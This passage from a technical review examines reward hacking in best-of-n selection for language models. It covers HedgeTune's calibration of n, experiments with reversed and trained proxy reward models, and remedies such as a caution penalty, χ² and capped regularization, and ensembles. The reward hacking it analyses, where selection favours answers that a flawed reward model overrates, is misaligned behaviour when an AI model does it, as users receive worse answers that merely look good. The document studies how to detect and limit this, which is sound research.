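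### Root-finding or trying every n

A more direct method uses the same pool, with the M answers to a question sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward. If BoN draws n answers from this pool with replacement, the answer in place i wins with probability (i/M)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/M)ⁿ. Multiplying each answer's true reward by its probability of winning and summing the results gives the expected true reward for that n. For 1,000 answers and every n up to 1,000, this takes a million small calculations, which a computer finishes almost at once, and it requires no new answers or labels.

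The result is the whole curve, including any second peak, any trough and both ends of the range. The same method works for BoP and SBoN with a grid of μ or λ values.

Khalaf and colleagues argue that HedgeTune can search for the maximum directly because there is at most one. They add that the calibration happens offline, needs only a small set of scored answers, and works with any language model and any proxy reward. Trying every n has the same practical advantages. Only the single-maximum argument is specific to root-finding, and it holds only under the extra condition on the true-reward curve. They also note that when only preference data are available, an ordinary hyperparameter search can still find a good setting.

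Root-finding reduces the arithmetic, requiring about ten slope estimates instead of evaluations at a thousand values of n. This could matter for SBoN, where each trial λ requires simulating many batches, or for someone who recalibrates very often. For BoN, the reduction is trivial compared with the work of obtaining true rewards. The exact location of the root also matters little when the peak is broad. In the worked example, every n from 9 to 17 gives an expected true reward within 3% of the maximum.

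## What the experiments show and how other remedies compare

The value of calibration depends on how far true reward falls beyond the hacking threshold. Khalaf and colleagues examined this with an artificially corrupted proxy, small trained reward models, and questions with checkable answers.

### A proxy with its top reversed

In the first setting, a small language model from the open Pythia family wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. A second Pythia model, trained on preferences between summaries, scored them, and these scores served as the true reward. To make the proxy reward, Khalaf and colleagues copied the scores but reversed the order of the top 5, 10, 15 or 20% of summaries, so that within this group a higher true reward meant a lower proxy reward.

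The graphs show a "calibrated reward" instead of the average true reward. Each selection was repeated 300 times, and the calibrated reward is the share of repeats in which the chosen summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than that of a randomly drawn one. Under both BoN and BoP, this share rose and then fell as n grew, and HedgeTune located the peaks. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ scored 10% higher than BoN from about n = 50 onward.

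This comparison gives SBoN an advantage because it uses the same n for both methods and tunes only λ. A developer with the same calibration data could instead lower n and keep plain BoN.

The 10% figure is also hard to reconcile with the formula in the paper's appendix. Under that formula, the summary with the highest proxy reward is at about the 95th percentile by true reward. If true rewards are percentiles, as the appendix describes, even always returning the best summary would score at most about 6% higher than strict BoN. The experiment probably used a harsher reversal or a different scale.

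The design also cannot test the theorem about a single turning point. The reversal produces a true-reward curve with a single peak, for which the theorem holds anyway, and the experiment uses only one post, so it does not average over different questions.

### Trained reward models

The second setting uses the dataset of Coste and colleagues. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues used these scores to label pairs of answers, as Gao and colleagues had done. They then trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either clean labels or 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among annotators. Four random seeds for each combination gave 32 proxies, each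 of which scored all the answers to 800 prompts.

The proxies behaved very differently from one another:

- **Reward hacking:** True reward rose and then fell. This happened even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data.
- **Immediate decline:** True reward fell as soon as selection began, so the best choice was n = 1, or λ = 0 for SBoN.
- **Reward grokking:** With noisy labels and 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, true reward fell or stayed flat at small and medium n, then rose suddenly at large n.

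Where hacking occurred, SBoN with a well-chosen λ reached the same maximum true reward as BoN and BoP, then stayed almost level as n grew further. Tuned SBoN therefore gave no better answers than tuned BoN, but with SBoN, drawing too many candidates did little harm beyond wasting computation.

The immediate declines are puzzling because they imply that proxy reward and true reward are negatively correlated, so the proxy ranks responses worse than chance. Noise in a quarter of the labels should not cause this, since most labels would still be correct. Failed training of some of these tiny models seems a likelier cause than the one Khalaf and colleagues suggest, which is that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may appear earlier. More data should make a proxy's ranking more accurate.

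Grokking is a practical problem for HedgeTune because the root it finds can then be a minimum of the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues left this problem to future work. They also did not report how many of the 32 proxies followed each pattern, so the experiment shows that all three patterns occur but not how common each is.

It is also a weak test of calibration. Khalaf and colleagues describe an ordinary hyperparameter search for this setting instead of root-finding, and in the first version of the paper they mention no separate prompts for testing the chosen values. With about ten million scored answers, chance hardly affects the position of the peak. A developer would have far fewer answers and would need the chosen values to work on new prompts. The thresholds probably don't carry over to modern systems, since Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more selection.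 And because the gold score comes from another model, AlpacaRM, any bias in that model counts as quality.

### Questions with checkable answers

The revised paper adds questions from mathematics and from MMLU Pro and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The answers are either right or wrong, which removes the need for a gold model. In their slides, Khalaf and colleagues report that hedging reduced reward hacking on these benchmarks and gave more true reward for the same departure from the reference model, even with 8-billion-parameter reward models. This is their most relevant evidence for current practice, although the slides do not give the size of the gain in words.

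Separate measurements in *From Curiosity to Caution* indicate how much there is to gain. Yu, Wu and Block had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, answer questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They used a reward model to select the best of n answers, with n up to 512. The first two rows below show the percentage of correct answers under plain BoN.

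| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best n | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, n = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty, n = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, n = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The first row shows the best result HedgeTune could achieve with BoN if it always found the best of the tested values of n. Compared with n = 512, this would gain about 8 percentage points on GSM8K, 3 on MATH-500 and 16 on BIG-Bench Hard.

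### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The other two rows show the remedy that Yu, Wu and Block propose, which they call caution. It corrects the scores instead of limiting the selection, on the assumption that reward models go wrong mainly on unusual answers. It works as follows:

1. Draw typical answers from the reference model.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on these answers.
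3. For each new candidate, measure the network's prediction error, which tends to be large for answers unlike those in its training data.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy reward, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The training needs prompts but no true rewards. For each candidate, the penalty costs about as much computation as the proxy reward itself.

At n = 512, caution beats perfectly tuned BoN on GSM8K but not on the other two benchmarks. The network was trained only on GSM8K questions, so the other two test how well it generalizes. Surprisingly, the penalty alone does best on both of those. This method selects the candidate with the smallest prediction error, roughly the most typical one, without using the proxy reward. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the proxy reward halves the accuracy. Much of the benefit there comes from avoiding a bad reward model, which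 caution only partly does.

Caution also has a setting to tune, the weight of the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Choosing a good weight requires some correct answers, as HedgeTune does, but the weight doesn't have to be exact, since all three tested weights from 0.6 to 1.0 gave about 80% or more. The theoretical guarantee covers only a simplified model with linear rewards and strong assumptions, in which caution's advantage over BoN grows at least in proportion to √(ln n).

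### Limiting how much likelier an answer can become

Another group of remedies changes how selection depends on n. BoN makes the top-ranked answers up to n times as likely as under the reference model, so every additional candidate makes selection stricter. As n grows, SBoN with a fixed λ approaches the tilted distribution. With percentiles as scores, that distribution makes no answer more than λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely as under the reference model, which is almost exactly 10 times for λ = 10. This limit is why true reward leveled off under tuned SBoN in the experiments.

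Huang and colleagues build a limit of this kind into an alternative to BoN. It maximizes proxy reward minus a penalty on the χ²-divergence, which is the squared ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the reference model's answers, minus one. Squaring the ratio penalizes large increases especially heavily. The solution gives each answer a weight proportional to the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds a threshold, or zero if it falls below. These weights grow linearly with proxy reward, whereas those of the tilted distribution grow exponentially. To sample from the solution, one draws answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

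Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a different penalty, which applies only to the part of an answer's new probability that exceeds M times its original probability. If the penalty is heavy enough to act as a strict cap, the best choice is to pick at random from the top 1/M of the ranking.

The following calculation compares the methods at settings that all give a mean proxy percentile of 0.95, with percentiles as scores:

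| Method | Setting | Largest increase in an answer's probability | Returned answers from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBoN with very large n | λ = 20 | 20 times | 18.1% |
| BoN | n = 19 | 19 times | 17.4% |
| χ² penalty | threshold 0.85 | 13.3 times | 12.9% |
| Strict cap | M = 10 | 10 times | 10.0% |

If the reward model fails only in the top 1%, the strict cap returns little more than half as many bad answers as SBoN at the same mean percentile. But SBoN with very large n is nearly the same as the tilted distribution, which has the lowest KL divergence of the four. BoP's near-optimality is defined by KL divergence, so it doesn't show that BoP handles errors at the top of the ranking well. *Whether or Where?* (2026) also focuses on the top of the ranking and presents calibration in the tail as a signal of reward hacking at a finite n.

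With a suitable penalty, both regularized methods are guaranteed not to perform worse as n grows. Extra candidates make the sample more accurate without making selection stricter. But someone still has to choose the penalty's strength, and a bad choice has much the same effect as a bad n. Selection favors overrated answers if the penalty is too weak, and good answers go unused if it is too strong.

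The χ² method has been less impressive in experiments than in theory. According to Sriraman and Block, optimally tuned BoN mostly beat it in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, either by giving better answers or by needing fewer candidates for the same quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the method as too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Block helped invent the method and is an author of all three papers.

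### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block also question whether average true reward is the right measure of success. Reward models learn from comparisons, and evaluators of open-ended writing usually ask which of two answers is better. Sriraman and Block therefore use the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better under the true reward than a random answer from the reference model, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often its ranking of two typical answers differs from the true reward's ranking.

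They prove that if this error is small, BoN with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate, although too large an n can still lead to reward hacking. Their capped method matches this performance and does not get worse as n grows. The χ² method can do arbitrarily worse than the capped one on win rate. Huang and colleagues had already found that well-tuned BoN is optimal for right-or-wrong questions.

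These results favor simple hedging, since they imply that BoN needs only the right n. They are consistent with caution's lead on GSM8K because the proofs cover methods that use only the candidates and their proxy rewards, while caution also uses the reward model's internal activations.

The analysis of the hacking threshold also applies to win rates. Replacing each answer's true reward with its percentile among the reference model's answers turns the average true reward into the win rate, and HedgeTune can search for the win rate's peak. But the optimal n may be different, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of a loss. A method that returns a slightly worse answer 1% of the time can have the same win rate as one that returns a dangerous answer 1% of the time. Sriraman and Block show that a small error in comparisons does not guarantee a good average true reward. The average true reward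 is more informative for safety, where rare bad answers matter most.

### Combining several scorers

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them can reduce the overestimation at its source. Suppose k models have errors with a standard deviation of one, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k). With four models, this is 0.50 if the errors are independent but 0.79 if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models cannot reduce it below about 0.71.

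The ensemble method in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* also adjusts the temperature of the reference model, which controls how varied its answers are. Once calibrated, the ensemble improved steadily as the number of samples grew and outperformed BoN with various reward models. The results depended heavily on the correlation between the components' errors, as the formula suggests. Both this method and HedgeTune need a set of true rewards, but the ensemble needs several reward models and HedgeTune needs only one.

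### Hedging outside language models

No one seems to have tested HedgeTune directly against these remedies yet. The closest independent test of hedging comes from robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with a verifier that scores candidates for both safety and task success. As n grew, selection increasingly favored candidates that the verifier had scored too highly.

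The experiment fixed n at 75 and compared BoN with SBoN at four values of λ from 0.5 to 16, on 60 cases with ten repetitions each. It measured how often the robot completed its task safely and how often it violated any constraint. No single λ was best on both measures for every type of verifier error, and the study describes the mitigation as modest.

Testing four preset values is a rougher search than HedgeTune's, and the comparison did not include stopping at a smaller n. But better calibration would not remove the conflict between safety and task success, which can peak at different settings. HedgeTune maximizes one true reward, so a developer who cares about both has to decide first how much success to give up for fewer violations.
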